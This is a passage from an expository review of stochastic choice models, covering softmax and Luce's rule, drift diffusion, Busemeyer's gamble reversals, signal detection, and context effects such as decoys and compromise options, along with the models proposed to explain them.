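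Pitis calls this last condition a strong assumption, and it is hard to see why people would satisfy it. Adding an option worth 0 to one worth 1 lowers a softmax chooser's average utility from 1 to 0.73, although it raises the value of the set in Pitis's sense. If people pick the worse option by mistake, 0.73 is a better measure of how well they do. Pitis proposes the axioms as a guide to designing artificial agents, unlike Luce, who wanted to describe people. The derivation also needs at least three options. With two, Thurstone's normal noise satisfies the conditions on choice probabilities too.

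### Evidence gathered before a deadline

In the drift diffusion model, a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model*, recordings from neurons that control eye movements are consistent with this model. During judgments about moving dots, the neurons' activity rose faster when more of the dots were moving, and it reached the same level just before each decision.

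Suppose the evidence for a over b drifts at a rate d, equal to u(a) − u(b), with random fluctuations that have a variance of s² per second. The person picks a when the total reaches h and b when it reaches −h. The probability of picking a is then

P(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−2hd/s²)).

This is softmax with a β of 2h/s². Sensitivity rises when the person demands more evidence and falls when the evidence is noisier.

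*Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2022) extends this to larger sets of options and a fixed deadline. The person starts with one option as the favourite, compares it with others one at a time, switches whenever another wins, and takes the current favourite when time runs out. After many comparisons, switches from a to b become about as common as switches from b to a. In a direct comparison, b wins exp(β(u(b) − u(a))) times as often as a. For the switches to balance, b must be the favourite that many times as often as a, which gives the softmax odds.

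Their full formula makes the probability of a after t seconds proportional to exp(β(t)u(a) + α(a)). The bias α(a) reflects what the person can take in immediately, such as the brand and price of a food, while β(t) grows as they study the rest of the label. Suppose a familiar brand starts with odds of 3 to 1 over an unfamiliar food whose utility is higher by 1. With no time to think (β = 0), the person picks the better food 25 percent of the time. This rises to 50 percent when β reaches about 1.1 and 87 percent when it reaches 3. If ignoring a message is the familiar response, people in a hurry may likewise ignore it even when acting on it has higher utility.

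With a single deadline, α and utility can't be told apart because choices depend only on their combined effect. Varying the deadline separates them. In experiments cited in the paper, people made worse food choices under time pressure, as a rising β(t) predicts.

Not every model with a deadline leads to softmax. If evidence builds up for t seconds with no threshold, its mean is dt and its standard deviation is s√t. The probability of choosing a then follows a normal curve, as in Thurstone's model, and sensitivity grows with the square root of time. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, describe a version in which earlier evidence fades from memory, so sensitivity levels off and some randomness remains however long the person deliberates.

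### Gambles against sure amounts

An experiment by the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer shows that sensitivity can depend on which options a person is comparing. As Rieskamp and colleagues describe it, people chose between a small sure amount and a gamble with an average payoff of zero. The payoffs had a standard deviation of 5 cents in the low-risk gamble and 50 cents in the high-risk gamble. Against a sure loss of 1 cent, people took the low-risk gamble 75 percent of the time and the high-risk gamble 56 percent of the time. Against a sure gain of 1 cent, they took the low-risk gamble 30 percent of the time and the high-risk gamble 50 percent of the time.

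No fixed utilities can produce this reversal. If people accept the low-risk gamble more often than the high-risk one when the alternative is a sure loss, the low-risk gamble must have the higher utility. They must then also accept it more often when the alternative is a sure gain, whatever the utility of that gain. This holds for softmax with any single β, and for every other rule in which the probability of acceptance rises with the gamble's utility and falls with that of the alternative.

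The original report, Busemeyer (1985), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, gives different sure amounts from the review but shows the same kind of reversal. In the first experiment, six psychology students attended 15 daily sessions and chose between a gamble and a sure −3, 0 or +3 cents, within a deadline of one, two or three seconds. They had to learn what the gambles paid from feedback after each choice. All six showed the reversal individually, which matters because averaging people who like risk with people who dislike it could produce a reversal that no individual shows.

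In the second experiment, another six students could sample a gamble's payoffs before choosing. The gambles again came in a safer and a riskier version, with standard deviations of 20 and 40 cents. When samples were free and the gamble's average payoff was zero, the students took the gamble at these rates:

| Sure amount | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10 cents | 74% | 56% |
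| Zero | 39% | 40% |
| Gain of 10 cents | 11% | 23% |

One simple account is that people judge a gamble by a handful of remembered or observed payoffs. Suppose a gamble's mean payoff is zero, and someone recalls four payoffs, averages them, and takes the gamble if the average beats a sure 3 cents. They will take it about 12 percent of the time if the payoffs have a standard deviation of 5 cents, and about 45 percent of the time if it is 50 cents. Against a sure loss of 3 cents, the figures are 88 and 55 percent. Higher variance moves both rates towards 50 percent, so people take an attractive gamble less often and an unattractive one more often.

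This suggests dividing the gap in utility by the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. Busemeyer and the psychologist James Townsend later proposed a similar rule. In softmax terms, β would be smaller for riskier gambles. The results in the table roughly fit this idea. Moving from a sure gain to a sure loss raises the log-odds of taking the safer gamble by 3.1 and the log-odds of taking the riskier one by 1.4, so doubling the standard deviation cut sensitivity by slightly more than half.

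The first experiment also complicates the idea that β grows with deliberation time. Students choosing between the low-risk gamble and a sure gain or loss picked the option with the higher average payoff 88.5 percent of the time with a one-second deadline and 93.7 percent with a three-second deadline. With the high-risk gamble, the rate fell from 67.6 to 59.3 percent. A single β(t) for all choices can't produce both changes, even with the fixed bias α added, because extra time would move both rates in the same direction.

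Busemeyer's explanation is that people start out leaning towards a sure gain and away from a sure loss, and that this lean happens to be right in this experiment. With little time, the lean decides many of the choices, but with more time the noisy evidence about the high-risk gamble outweighs it. The second experiment supports this. When the sure amount was always zero and the gamble's average varied, the lean couldn't help people choose correctly, and making samples free raised accuracy from 80 to 98 percent for the safer gamble and from 71 to 85 percent for the riskier one. When the sure amount varied instead, free samples again slightly reduced accuracy for the riskier gamble, although two of the six students didn't show this pattern.

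### Violations of strong stochastic transitivity

Busemeyer's reversal is closely related to violations of strong stochastic transitivity. This rule requires the preference between the top and bottom of three options to be at least as strong as the preference within either of the other two pairs. Rieskamp and colleagues report that choices violated the rule in 25 percent of triples in a 1961 study of gambles with different variances, and in 26 percent in a 1962 study of gambles for cigarettes. In a 1971 study, where people chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, the rate was 46 percent.

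These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many violations chance would produce. Researchers estimate each choice rate from a limited number of choices, so even someone who followed Luce's rule exactly would sometimes appear to violate the condition. In the extreme case where a person likes three options equally, chance alone would produce violations in about three quarters of triples. The three observed preferences form a cycle a quarter of the time, which violates the condition. Otherwise, the condition holds only if the strongest preference is the one between the top and bottom options, which happens a third of the time.

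Violations that follow a predictable pattern are better evidence. Mellers and Biagini reanalysed several data sets and found that people give more weight to a difference between options when the options are otherwise similar. This could explain why people chose A over C only 51 percent of the time in the three gambles described earlier. The result held with and without real payment. However, the original study asked how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other, and the review converted the answers into choice rates.

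Letting the noise differ between pairs isn't enough to explain that result. The standard deviation of the utility difference for A versus C can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations for A versus B and B versus C. If average utilities are fixed, the average difference between A and C divided by its standard deviation must therefore be at least as large as the smaller of the same ratios for the other two pairs. People should then have chosen A over C at least as often as they chose A over B, which was 59 percent of the time. Sampling error might explain the shortfall, but if it doesn't, average utilities must change with the comparison.

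In Mellers and Biagini's model of choice between two gambles, the weight on prizes shrinks as the gap between the chances of winning grows, and the weight on chances shrinks as the gap between the prizes grows. A gamble therefore has no single utility that carries over from one pair to the next.

### Signal detection and the number of options

Signal detection theory is Thurstone's idea applied to perception and memory. In a memory test with n items, each item evokes a feeling of familiarity with normally distributed noise, and the person picks the one that feels most familiar. The measure d′ is how much more familiar the correct item feels on average than a wrong one, in standard deviations of the noise. Softmax instead gives the correct item a strength of β and the wrong ones a strength of zero, so the chance of a correct answer is exp(β)/(exp(β) + n − 1).

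Showing more wrong items at the test should make it harder without changing how well people remember, so a good measure of memory should stay constant. Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues (2023), in *How do people build up visual memory representations from sensory evidence?*, used this to compare the two models. In their first experiment, 30 people saw four coloured circles for one second and then had to pick out the colour of one of them. In the second, another 30 saw five photographs of objects in quick succession and had to pick out one they had seen. The average estimates were as follows:

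| Items to choose from | β, colours | d′, colours | β, objects | d′, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.42 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.86 | 1.96 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.98 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 3.07 | 1.84 | not tested | not tested |

Softmax and signal detection fitted about equally well when each model's parameter could vary with the number of items. When the parameter had to stay the same, signal detection fitted better in both experiments. For objects, signal detection's d′ still rose by 13 percent between two and eight items, while softmax's β rose by 35 percent.

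Normal noise can explain much of the rise in β. An item picked from eight has to beat seven rivals, which usually takes a high draw. With normal noise, high draws are disproportionately likely to come from the item with the higher average. With a d′ of 1.42, the odds of picking the correct item rather than a particular wrong one are about 5 to 1 with two items and nearly 8 to 1 with eight. Softmax with a fixed β would keep these odds the same, so the fitted β has to rise.

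An analyst who estimated the softmax β from the two-item object tests would predict that people get 44 percent of the eight-item tests right. Using d′ in the same way gives about 53 percent. The β fitted to the eight-item tests themselves implies about 59 percent, so the softmax prediction is about 15 points too low and the d′ prediction is about 6 points too low.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that normal noise arises because people add up or average many small signals, while Gumbel noise would arise if they used only the strongest one. But in 2021 the psychologist Klaus Oberauer compared many models of visual memory and found that softmax fitted better than signal detection. Robinson and colleagues object that he compared only how well the models fit and didn't test whether their parameters stayed stable. Their own test seems more relevant to predicting choices from a set of a new size.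 These tests have a correct answer, though, and the noise in people's preferences may behave differently.

### Normal noise with different variances, and options that people rule out

Economists call a choice model with normal noise a probit. The simplest probit is Thurstone's model with the same independent noise for every option, and like softmax, it can't explain Busemeyer's reversal. More general probits let the noise differ in size between options or be correlated between them, and they can produce the reversal by giving the high-risk gamble more noise. But they have more parameters to estimate, and Rieskamp and colleagues complain that such models often describe effects after the fact without predicting them.

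Another weakness of softmax is that it gives every option some chance of being chosen, however bad it is. Threshold rules address this by excluding some options. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) gives each option a range of utilities as well as a single value. The person first drops any option whose whole range lies below that of another, then chooses among the rest by Luce's ratio. For example, suppose people drop any option worth less than a fifth of the best one. From options worth 10, 4 and 1, they drop the last and choose the others 71 and 29 percent of the time. But if they are offered only the options worth 4 and 1, they choose the worse one 20 percent of the time, because 1 is more than a fifth of 4.

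Horan proves that two conditions from Luce's 1959 book characterise this model. One is the original choice axiom, including an often ignored part about options with zero probability. The other is a weak form of transitivity, which requires that people never choose C over A in either of two cases. In the first, they never choose B over A and choose B over C at least half the time. In the second, they choose A over B at least half the time and never choose C over B.

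Under a threshold rule, people could reject a terrible offer every time, which seems more realistic than accepting it once in 22,000 times. But the rule also makes the chance of acceptance jump suddenly. With a cut-off of one fifth, it falls from about 17 percent to zero as soon as the offer's value drops below a fifth of the value of doing nothing. Mosteller and Nogee's smooth acceptance curves make such a large jump unlikely, though they don't rule out a smaller one. Threshold rules also don't help explain Busemeyer's results, because people chose every option some of the time, and in that case the rule reduces to Luce's.

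### When one β is good enough

With two options and the same amount of noise in every comparison, softmax and probit curves are almost identical, so the choice between them hardly matters. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about tests with several possible answers. The Rasch model, which uses the same S-shaped curve as two-option softmax, approximates signal detection well as long as the number of answers is small and the same for every question.

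Differences in noise between comparisons are more of a problem for a single parameter. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, defends the parameter as a measure of how closely a person's choices follow expected utility, separate from what the person believes or wants. This measure is useful for summarizing one task, but it may not carry over to another. In Busemeyer's first experiment, the log-odds of a correct choice with a three-second deadline were about seven times as large for the low-risk gamble as for the high-risk one. The same students would seem very sensitive to expected utility or barely sensitive, depending on which gamble the analyst used.

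The same problem could arise with requests. Someone who has filled in a form many times knows what it involves, while a request to "help with a project" could mean almost anything. If the vaguer request makes the comparison with doing nothing twice as noisy, β falls by half, say from 1 to 0.5. When agreeing is worse than doing nothing by one unit of utility, people would agree to fill in the form 27 percent of the time and to help with the project 38 percent of the time. When agreeing is better by one unit, the rates would be 73 and 62 percent. An analyst who assumed the same β for both requests would wrongly conclude that their utilities differed.

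## How other options change which one is chosen

Under Luce's rule, adding a new option reduces the share of every existing option by the same proportion. People's choices depart from this in three well-studied context effects, the similarity, compromise and attraction effects, all of which violate constant odds (IIA). The attraction effect can also violate regularity, because the new option can raise the share of an existing one.

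How much of the model needs changing depends on whether regularity holds, meaning that adding an option never raises an existing option's share. Suppose people always choose the option with the highest momentary utility, and adding an option doesn't change the utilities of the others. An option that wasn't the best before the addition can't become the best afterwards, so no existing option's share can rise. This is true for any distribution of noise, including noise shared by similar options. Better assumptions about noise can therefore explain the similarity effect, but a rise in an existing option's share means that utilities depend on which other options are available.

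### Similar options split their share

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu imagined a music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of Debussy's quartet. Suppose this person picks Beethoven 60 percent of the time. A shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, which the music lover likes just as much. Luce's rule predicts 37.5 percent for each Beethoven recording and 25 percent for Debussy. It seems more plausible that the two Beethoven recordings split the original 60 percent evenly and Debussy keeps its 40 percent. Debussy would then be chosen more often than either Beethoven recording, although it was chosen less often than the first one when only those two were available. This reversal would violate even the weaker version of IIA, which concerns only the order of the options.

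Transport researchers make the same point with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's rule gives each of the three options a third, so adding the red bus would cut driving from 50 to 33 percent. But the commuter would probably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of driving rather than taking the blue bus would then double from 1:1 to 2:1. Neither original option's share would rise, so regularity would still hold.

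Softmax fails here because it gives each option independent noise, which is implausible when the options are identical, as with the buses or the cups of coffee.

Differences between people can produce the same pattern in group data, even if every individual follows Luce's rule exactly. Suppose half of commuters value the car at 9 and any bus at 1, and the other half do the reverse. With one bus, the car and the bus get 50 percent each. With two buses, the car gets 82 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, for an average of 44 percent, and each bus gets 28 percent. The overall odds of car against blue bus rise to about 1.5 to 1, although no individual's odds change. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real context effect with a survey that asks each person only once.

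Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, tried to separate the two. They asked people which of three or four pictures of food looked most similar to a target picture, because people should differ less on this than on what they want to eat. In one survey, they designed the questions to produce context effects. For example, people chose a kiwi more often relative to a raspberry when the third option was a strawberry than when it was a pear. In the other survey, they drew the pictures at random from a set of 100 and created further questions by removing one option at a time.

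In both surveys, the odds of choosing one option over another changed with the other options available. These departures from constant odds were about as large for the random questions as for the designed ones, relative to how much the options differed in similarity to the target. In the random survey, a typical departure would change a 50–50 split between two options to about 57–43. Corrêa and colleagues checked whether some people answered unusually and found no clear sign of it after removing one outlier. But their check measures only the gap between the most and least typical respondents, so it could miss two groups that differ moderately. The study also concerns judgments of similarity, which may behave differently from preferences.

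### Middle options gain

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that an option would gain share when adding another option made it the middle one, because a compromise is easy to justify. Simonson tested this with 372 students who chose among televisions, calculators, mouthwashes and other products. On average, a product's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the compromise than when it wasn't.

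The best-known example comes from Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, who used pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shopping catalogue:

| Camera | Price | Share, two cameras | Share, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

With the most expensive camera taking 21 percent, Luce's rule would leave the other two with 39.5 percent each. Instead, the odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from even to 2.6 to 1. This also contradicts the similarity effect, because the new camera is more like the middle one than the cheapest and so should have taken more of the middle one's share. The middle camera's share rose by 7 points, which would break regularity, but with just over 100 people in each group, a rise of that size could easily be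 chance.

One explanation is that people learn from the set of options. Someone who doesn't know how good a camera they need may reasonably infer from the range on offer that a mid-priced one suits most buyers. *Extending Compromise Models* notes that researchers still dispute whether the compromise effect comes from such inferences or is a bias. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera study after showing everyone the same five cameras, and the effect remained. This counts against the idea that the third camera changed people's choices because they learned from it what was on the market.

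Simonson's experiment with calculator batteries is even harder to reconcile with Luce's rule. One battery lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent chance of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent chance. When people saw only these two, 57 percent chose the 12-hour battery. When the list also included an out-of-stock 10-hour battery, 66 percent chose the 12-hour one, and when it included an out-of-stock 16-hour battery, only 40 percent did. The available options were the same all three times, so any model in which choice shares depend only on the available options has to predict the same shares each time.

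A middle option does not always draw equally from the two extremes. Simonson and Tversky offered people a cheap cassette player for about $40, a better one for $65 and a top model for $150. In a choice between the cheapest and the most expensive, people split 51 to 49. When all three were offered, 9 percent chose the cheapest and 43 percent the most expensive. Luce's rule, with values taken from the cheapest player's results in pairs, predicts about 31 percent for the cheapest. People seem to avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price. Simonson and Tversky speculate that this is because quality is the goal of a purchase and price is only the means.

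### Decoys and the option they resemble

An option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that one option dominates but another doesn't makes the dominating option more popular. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of two laptops, one weighing 6 pounds with a 15-inch screen and the other weighing 3 pounds with a 13-inch screen. The decoy weighs 3.5 pounds and also has a 13-inch screen, so the light laptop dominates it but the large-screen laptop doesn't. Adding the decoy can increase the share of the light laptop, called the target, even though hardly anyone should want the decoy itself.

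Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first showed in 1982 that adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, can raise the share of people who choose that other option. In Simonson's 1989 experiment, 31 percent of people chose a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 over a $2.80 one rated 75. When the set also contained a $2.20 six-pack rated 65, the share choosing the $1.90 beer rose to 43 percent. In a choice between two cars, a decoy raised one car's share from 39 to 62 percent.

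Simonson and Tversky found a similar pattern in a study where a tenth of the participants would receive what they chose. When the options were $6 or a Cross pen, 36 percent chose the pen. When the options also included an unattractive pen, 46 percent chose the Cross pen and 2 percent chose the unattractive one. The 10-point rise is weak evidence by itself, because a difference that large would occur fairly often by chance in groups of this size.

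One explanation for the attraction effect, from Simonson, is that dominance gives people a reason they can defend. He found a larger effect among students who expected to justify their choices to the class. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that the effect also occurs in hummingbirds, frogs and slime moulds. If so, Simonson's account can't be the whole explanation. Simonson and Tversky instead proposed contrast, in which a pen seems better next to a worse pen, just as a circle looks larger next to small circles.

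Options that are no longer available can still affect choices by contrast. In another of their experiments, people first chose among gifts of cash plus coupons for books or CDs. A coupon effectively cost $5 in one group's choices and $15 in the other's. Both groups then faced the same new choices, in which a coupon effectively cost $10. In the group used to $5 coupons, 73 percent chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47 percent in the other group. An analyst who records only the current choice set will miss part of the cause if utilities also depend on what people recently saw.

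### How dependable the effects are

The attraction effect became a standard example of irrational choice, but most demonstrations of it described products by two numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as fruit, hotel rooms shown in photographs and drinks that people could taste. Adding a decoy raised the target's share in only 3 studies, by at most 5 percentage points, and lowered it in 14. Some of this fall is inevitable, because a few people pick the decoy. But even among people who chose one of the two original options, the target's share rose in only 7 of the 19 studies, sometimes by less than a point.

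Some of these decoys may have put people off the target. A mouldy orange could make oranges in general less appetising, and the decoy for a brand of spring water was another spring water called "Duck Fart". Frederick and colleagues' experiments with gambles avoid this problem. People chose between a 73 percent chance of a smaller prize and a 28 percent chance of a larger one, sometimes with a decoy slightly worse than the riskier gamble. The chances of winning appeared either as numbers or as the shaded part of a wheel:

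| Prizes | Chances shown as | Riskier gamble, no decoy | Riskier gamble, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197 or $516 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| $197 or $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| $12 or $33 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| $12 or $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

Adding the decoy violated regularity by a wide margin when the chances were shown as numbers, but it had almost no effect when they were shown as wheels. People rarely chose the decoy in either case, so they presumably saw that it was worse. In a further experiment with wheels, the effect did not appear even when people wrote down their estimates of the chances before choosing.

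Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product and got 11 reliable results. That is more than the four or five that chance would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold, but fewer than they expected given the studies' statistical power. Attempts that described the products only with numbers succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for those that used words or pictures.

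The largest recent test, by Hasan and colleagues, gave more favourable results. They recruited 2,293 people online and registered their methods and analyses in advance. The 24 conditions varied in whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, how the table was laid out, and the order of the three options. People chose the target more often than its competitor in all 24 conditions, and the difference was statistically reliable in 23. On average, they chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with graphs and when the competitor was between the target and the decoy, which makes those two harder to compare.

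The choice of products also matters. Hasan and colleagues took some of theirs from an earlier study that had already found strong effects. For their new products alone, the effect was reliable in only 11 of the 24 conditions, partly because splitting the data left fewer choices per condition. Bar graphs still show each attribute as an exact quantity, unlike a taste or a photograph of a hotel room, so the study doesn't contradict Frederick and colleagues on realistic options. The evidence on perception is also mixed. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, reported the effect when people judged which rectangle had the largest area. Frederick and colleagues failed to reproduce this result with picnickers, but several later experiments have succeeded.

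A ratio of 1.5 to 1 between target and competitor implies only a small rise in the target's share. Each product in the registered report served equally often as target and competitor, so the target's average share without a decoy is 50 percent. In the earlier studies that Hasan and colleagues used to plan theirs, people chose the decoy 5 to 10 percent of the time. If the same happened here, the target's share with a decoy was between 54 and 57 percent. If a sixth of people had chosen the decoy, the target's share wouldn't have risen at all at the same ratio.

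*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. It also found that all three effects reliably changed an option's share relative to its rival, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly changed its absolute share. The evidence against constant odds is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity. Cai and Pleskac add that nearly all the studies used one arrangement of the options' attributes, so the size of the effects in other arrangements is largely unknown.

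### Decoy plans on a subscription site

Laboratory participants usually don't spend their own money, so Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, studied pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists and other creators a monthly fee. A creator might offer a basic plan for 300 yen and a fuller one for 500 yen. The decoy would be a 1,000-yen plan with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan.

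Kato and colleagues emailed a random group of creators, but not a control group, encouraging them to add a decoy plan. Only 4.4 percent of the emailed creators added one, compared with 0.9 percent of the control group. The researchers used this small difference to estimate the effect on creators who added a decoy because of the email. Over the whole sample, the increase in sales fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). It was clear only among creators with middling sales.

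The paper reports that increase as about 5.7 percent, but the underlying estimate is 5.75 on the scale of the natural logarithm of sales, which would mean that sales rose by a factor of about 300. This implausible figure suggests that too few creators responded to the email to estimate the size of the effect with any useful precision.

The extra sales also fit the attraction effect poorly. They came from middling creators gaining subscribers, with no clear change in the average payment overall, whereas a decoy should raise the average payment by moving people from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan. Growth in payments on the two original plans did give some sign of such a shift. The email might also have prompted creators to promote their pages. And the new plan isn't a decoy for a fan who is glad to support an artist by paying 1,000 yen for 500 yen's worth of rewards, as some may be. The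 experiment is better evidence that adding a plan can increase sales than that it does so by making another plan look good.

### Repairs that keep regularity

The simplest repairs give similar options shared noise. In the *nested logit*, the analyst sorts options into groups, or nests, and lets the noise be correlated within each nest. With β at 1, a nest counts in the overall choice as if it were one option with the value

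(Σ exp(u(a)/λ))^λ, with the sum over the options in the nest.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the noise is independent and the model is ordinary softmax. As λ approaches 0, the options in a nest become perfect substitutes. If the car and both buses have utilities of 0, the two-bus nest has a value of 2^λ, and the probability of driving is 1/(1 + 2^λ). That is 33 percent when λ is 1, 41 percent when it is 0.5, and close to 50 percent when it is near 0.

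The same formula helps with the charity's three donation buttons. If they are near-copies, putting them in one nest with a λ of 0.5 lowers the predicted response rate from 75 percent under Luce's rule to 63 percent. This is a sensible correction, but the analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together. Within a nest, the odds between two options still don't depend on the others, so the model also fails if the analyst misses that some of the nest's options are more alike than others.

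The *mixed logit* keeps independent noise for each person but lets people differ in how much weight they give to features such as price and comfort. The commuters who valued the car at 9 or 1 are a small example. A new cheap car then mostly takes buyers from an old cheap car, because both appeal to people who care about price. The model needs no nests, and McFadden and the economist Kenneth Train proved that it can approximate any model in which people choose the option with the highest random utility. Rieskamp and colleagues object that this flexibility makes it hard to predict how a new option will change people's choices.

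Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, from 1972, attributes the variation in choices to how one person decides. An aspect is a desirable feature that an option has or lacks. The person picks an aspect with a probability proportional to its value, eliminates every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left. Suppose the car has aspects worth 1 in total. Each bus also has aspects worth 1, of which 0.8 are common to both buses and 0.2 belong to that bus alone. With one bus, the person drives half the time. With two, the aspects total 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the person drives with probability 1/2.2, or 45 percent, and takes each bus 27 percent of the time. If the options have no aspects in common, the model reduces to Luce's rule.

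In 2014, the economists Faruk Gul, Paulo Natenzon and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a similar model, the *attribute rule*, which applies Luce's formula twice. The person first picks an attribute from those present in the set, with a probability proportional to its value. They then pick an option, with a probability proportional to how strongly it has that attribute. If private and public transport are attributes of equal value, a commuter picks "public" half the time, and the two buses split that half. A second bus adds no new attribute, so it doesn't reduce the chance of choosing the car. Unlike elimination by aspects, the rule always has two steps, however many options there are.

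All four models can produce the similarity effect, and none can produce an attraction effect that breaks regularity. They differ on the compromise effect. Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects can't produce it, and say that nested and mixed logit can. But a nested logit would need to put the cheapest and most expensive cameras, the two least alike, in one nest and the middle camera by itself. Even then, the middle camera could at best keep its original 50 percent. The attribute rule can produce much the same choice patterns as mixed logit, because it is essentially equivalent to choosing the option with the highest random utility, as Gul and colleagues proved.

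### Models where options change each other's utility

To explain why an option's share can rise when another option is added, a model has to let options affect each other's value. Tversky and Simonson's 1993 *componential context theory* does this by adding to each option's own worth a score for how it compares with every other option. In each comparison, the score is the option's advantages divided by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages. Disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size, and the difference increases with size.

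Suppose neighbouring cameras differ by one unit on both quality and price, and the two extremes differ by two. Let a disadvantage of d units count as d + d², so one unit counts as 2 and two units count as 6. The middle camera scores 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, against each neighbour, for a total of 0.67. An extreme camera also scores 0.33 against the middle one but only 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25, against the other extreme, for a total of 0.58. Offering all three cameras therefore favours the middle one. The theory also predicts the decoy effect, because the target has only advantages over the decoy and scores the full 1 in that comparison. But it can't produce the similarity effect, so it gets the red and blue buses wrong.

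*Decision field theory* covers all three effects by describing how preferences build up over time. At each moment the person attends to one attribute, and each option's preference state changes according to

Pₜ(a) = s × Pₜ₋₁(a) + Uₜ(a) − Σ c(a, b) × Pₜ₋₁(b), with the sum over the other options b.

Here s is how much of the previous state the person retains, Uₜ(a) is how good option a looks on the current attribute, and c(a, b) is how strongly option b inhibits option a. Similar options inhibit each other more. The person chooses the first option whose state reaches a threshold.

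The similarity effect comes from shifting attention. When the commuter thinks about pollution, preferences for both buses rise together, so the buses split the wins. The attraction effect comes from inhibition. A decoy looks bad next to the target, so its state tends to become negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the states of nearby options. If the decoy's state is −2 and c is 0.1 for the target and 0 for the distant competitor, the next step adds 0.2 to the target and nothing to the competitor. The *leaky competing accumulator* also lets attention shift and preferences build up over time, but it explains decoys by a greater sensitivity to disadvantages than to advantages, as in componential context theory.

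Both models use one set of mechanisms to explain more than the repairs based on noise do. Hasan and colleagues cite evidence that the compromise and attraction effects often occur together, and that the similarity effect tends to be weaker where those two are strong. A common mechanism would explain this pattern.

It is less clear how deliberation affects violations of regularity. Decision field theory predicts that they grow as people deliberate, and Rieskamp and colleagues cite several experiments in which they did. Kato and colleagues review later work that found the opposite, with a larger attraction effect in people who relied on intuition or had just done a tiring mental task. One of their sources, a 2024 paper, found that the effect declined as people revised their first choices. The theory can't be right about all of these studies unless they differ in some way that matters.

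These models also start from numbers for each attribute, so they don't explain why a wheel display removes the attraction effect or why the order of the options matters. More recent models assume that people are more likely to compare adjacent options, which accounts for the effect of order.

| Model | Similarity | Compromise | Attraction that breaks regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule, softmax | No | No | No |
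| Nested logit | Yes | Only with odd nests | No |
| Mixed logit, attribute rule | Yes | If no share rises | No |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | No | No |
| Componential context theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decision field theory, leaky competing accumulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Learning context effects from data

Another approach keeps the softmax formula but lets each option's utility depend on the whole set. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this utility into the option's own worth, a term for the presence of each other option, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. The three effects then correspond to the signs of particular terms. A similar rival adds a negative term to an option's utility, a decoy adds a positive term to its target's utility, and two extremes together add a positive term to the utility of the option between them.

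A single term can represent the decoy's effect in Simonson and Tversky's pen experiment. Without the decoy, 36 percent of people chose the Cross pen and 64 percent chose the cash, so with β at 1, the pen's utility was 0.58 units below that of the cash. With the decoy, 46 percent chose the pen and 52 percent chose the cash, which reduces the gap to 0.12. The decoy therefore raised the pen's utility relative to the cash by about 0.45.

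The full model can fit all three effects but predicts none of them, because its utilities can change freely from set to set. The number of terms also grows quickly with the size of the set, reaching 512 for each option's utility in a set of ten. DeepHalo uses a neural network to estimate these terms from the options' features and lets the analyst cap how many options can interact at once.

Such a model should be judged by how well it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. On a set of shopping trips in the San Francisco area, plain softmax assigned a typical probability of 18 percent to the means of transport that people took, and DeepHalo assigned 22 percent. For bookings at a hotel, the figures were 46 and 47 percent. A version of DeepHalo limited to interactions among at most three options fitted the shopping trips almost as well as the full model, which suggests that interactions among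 more options mattered little there.

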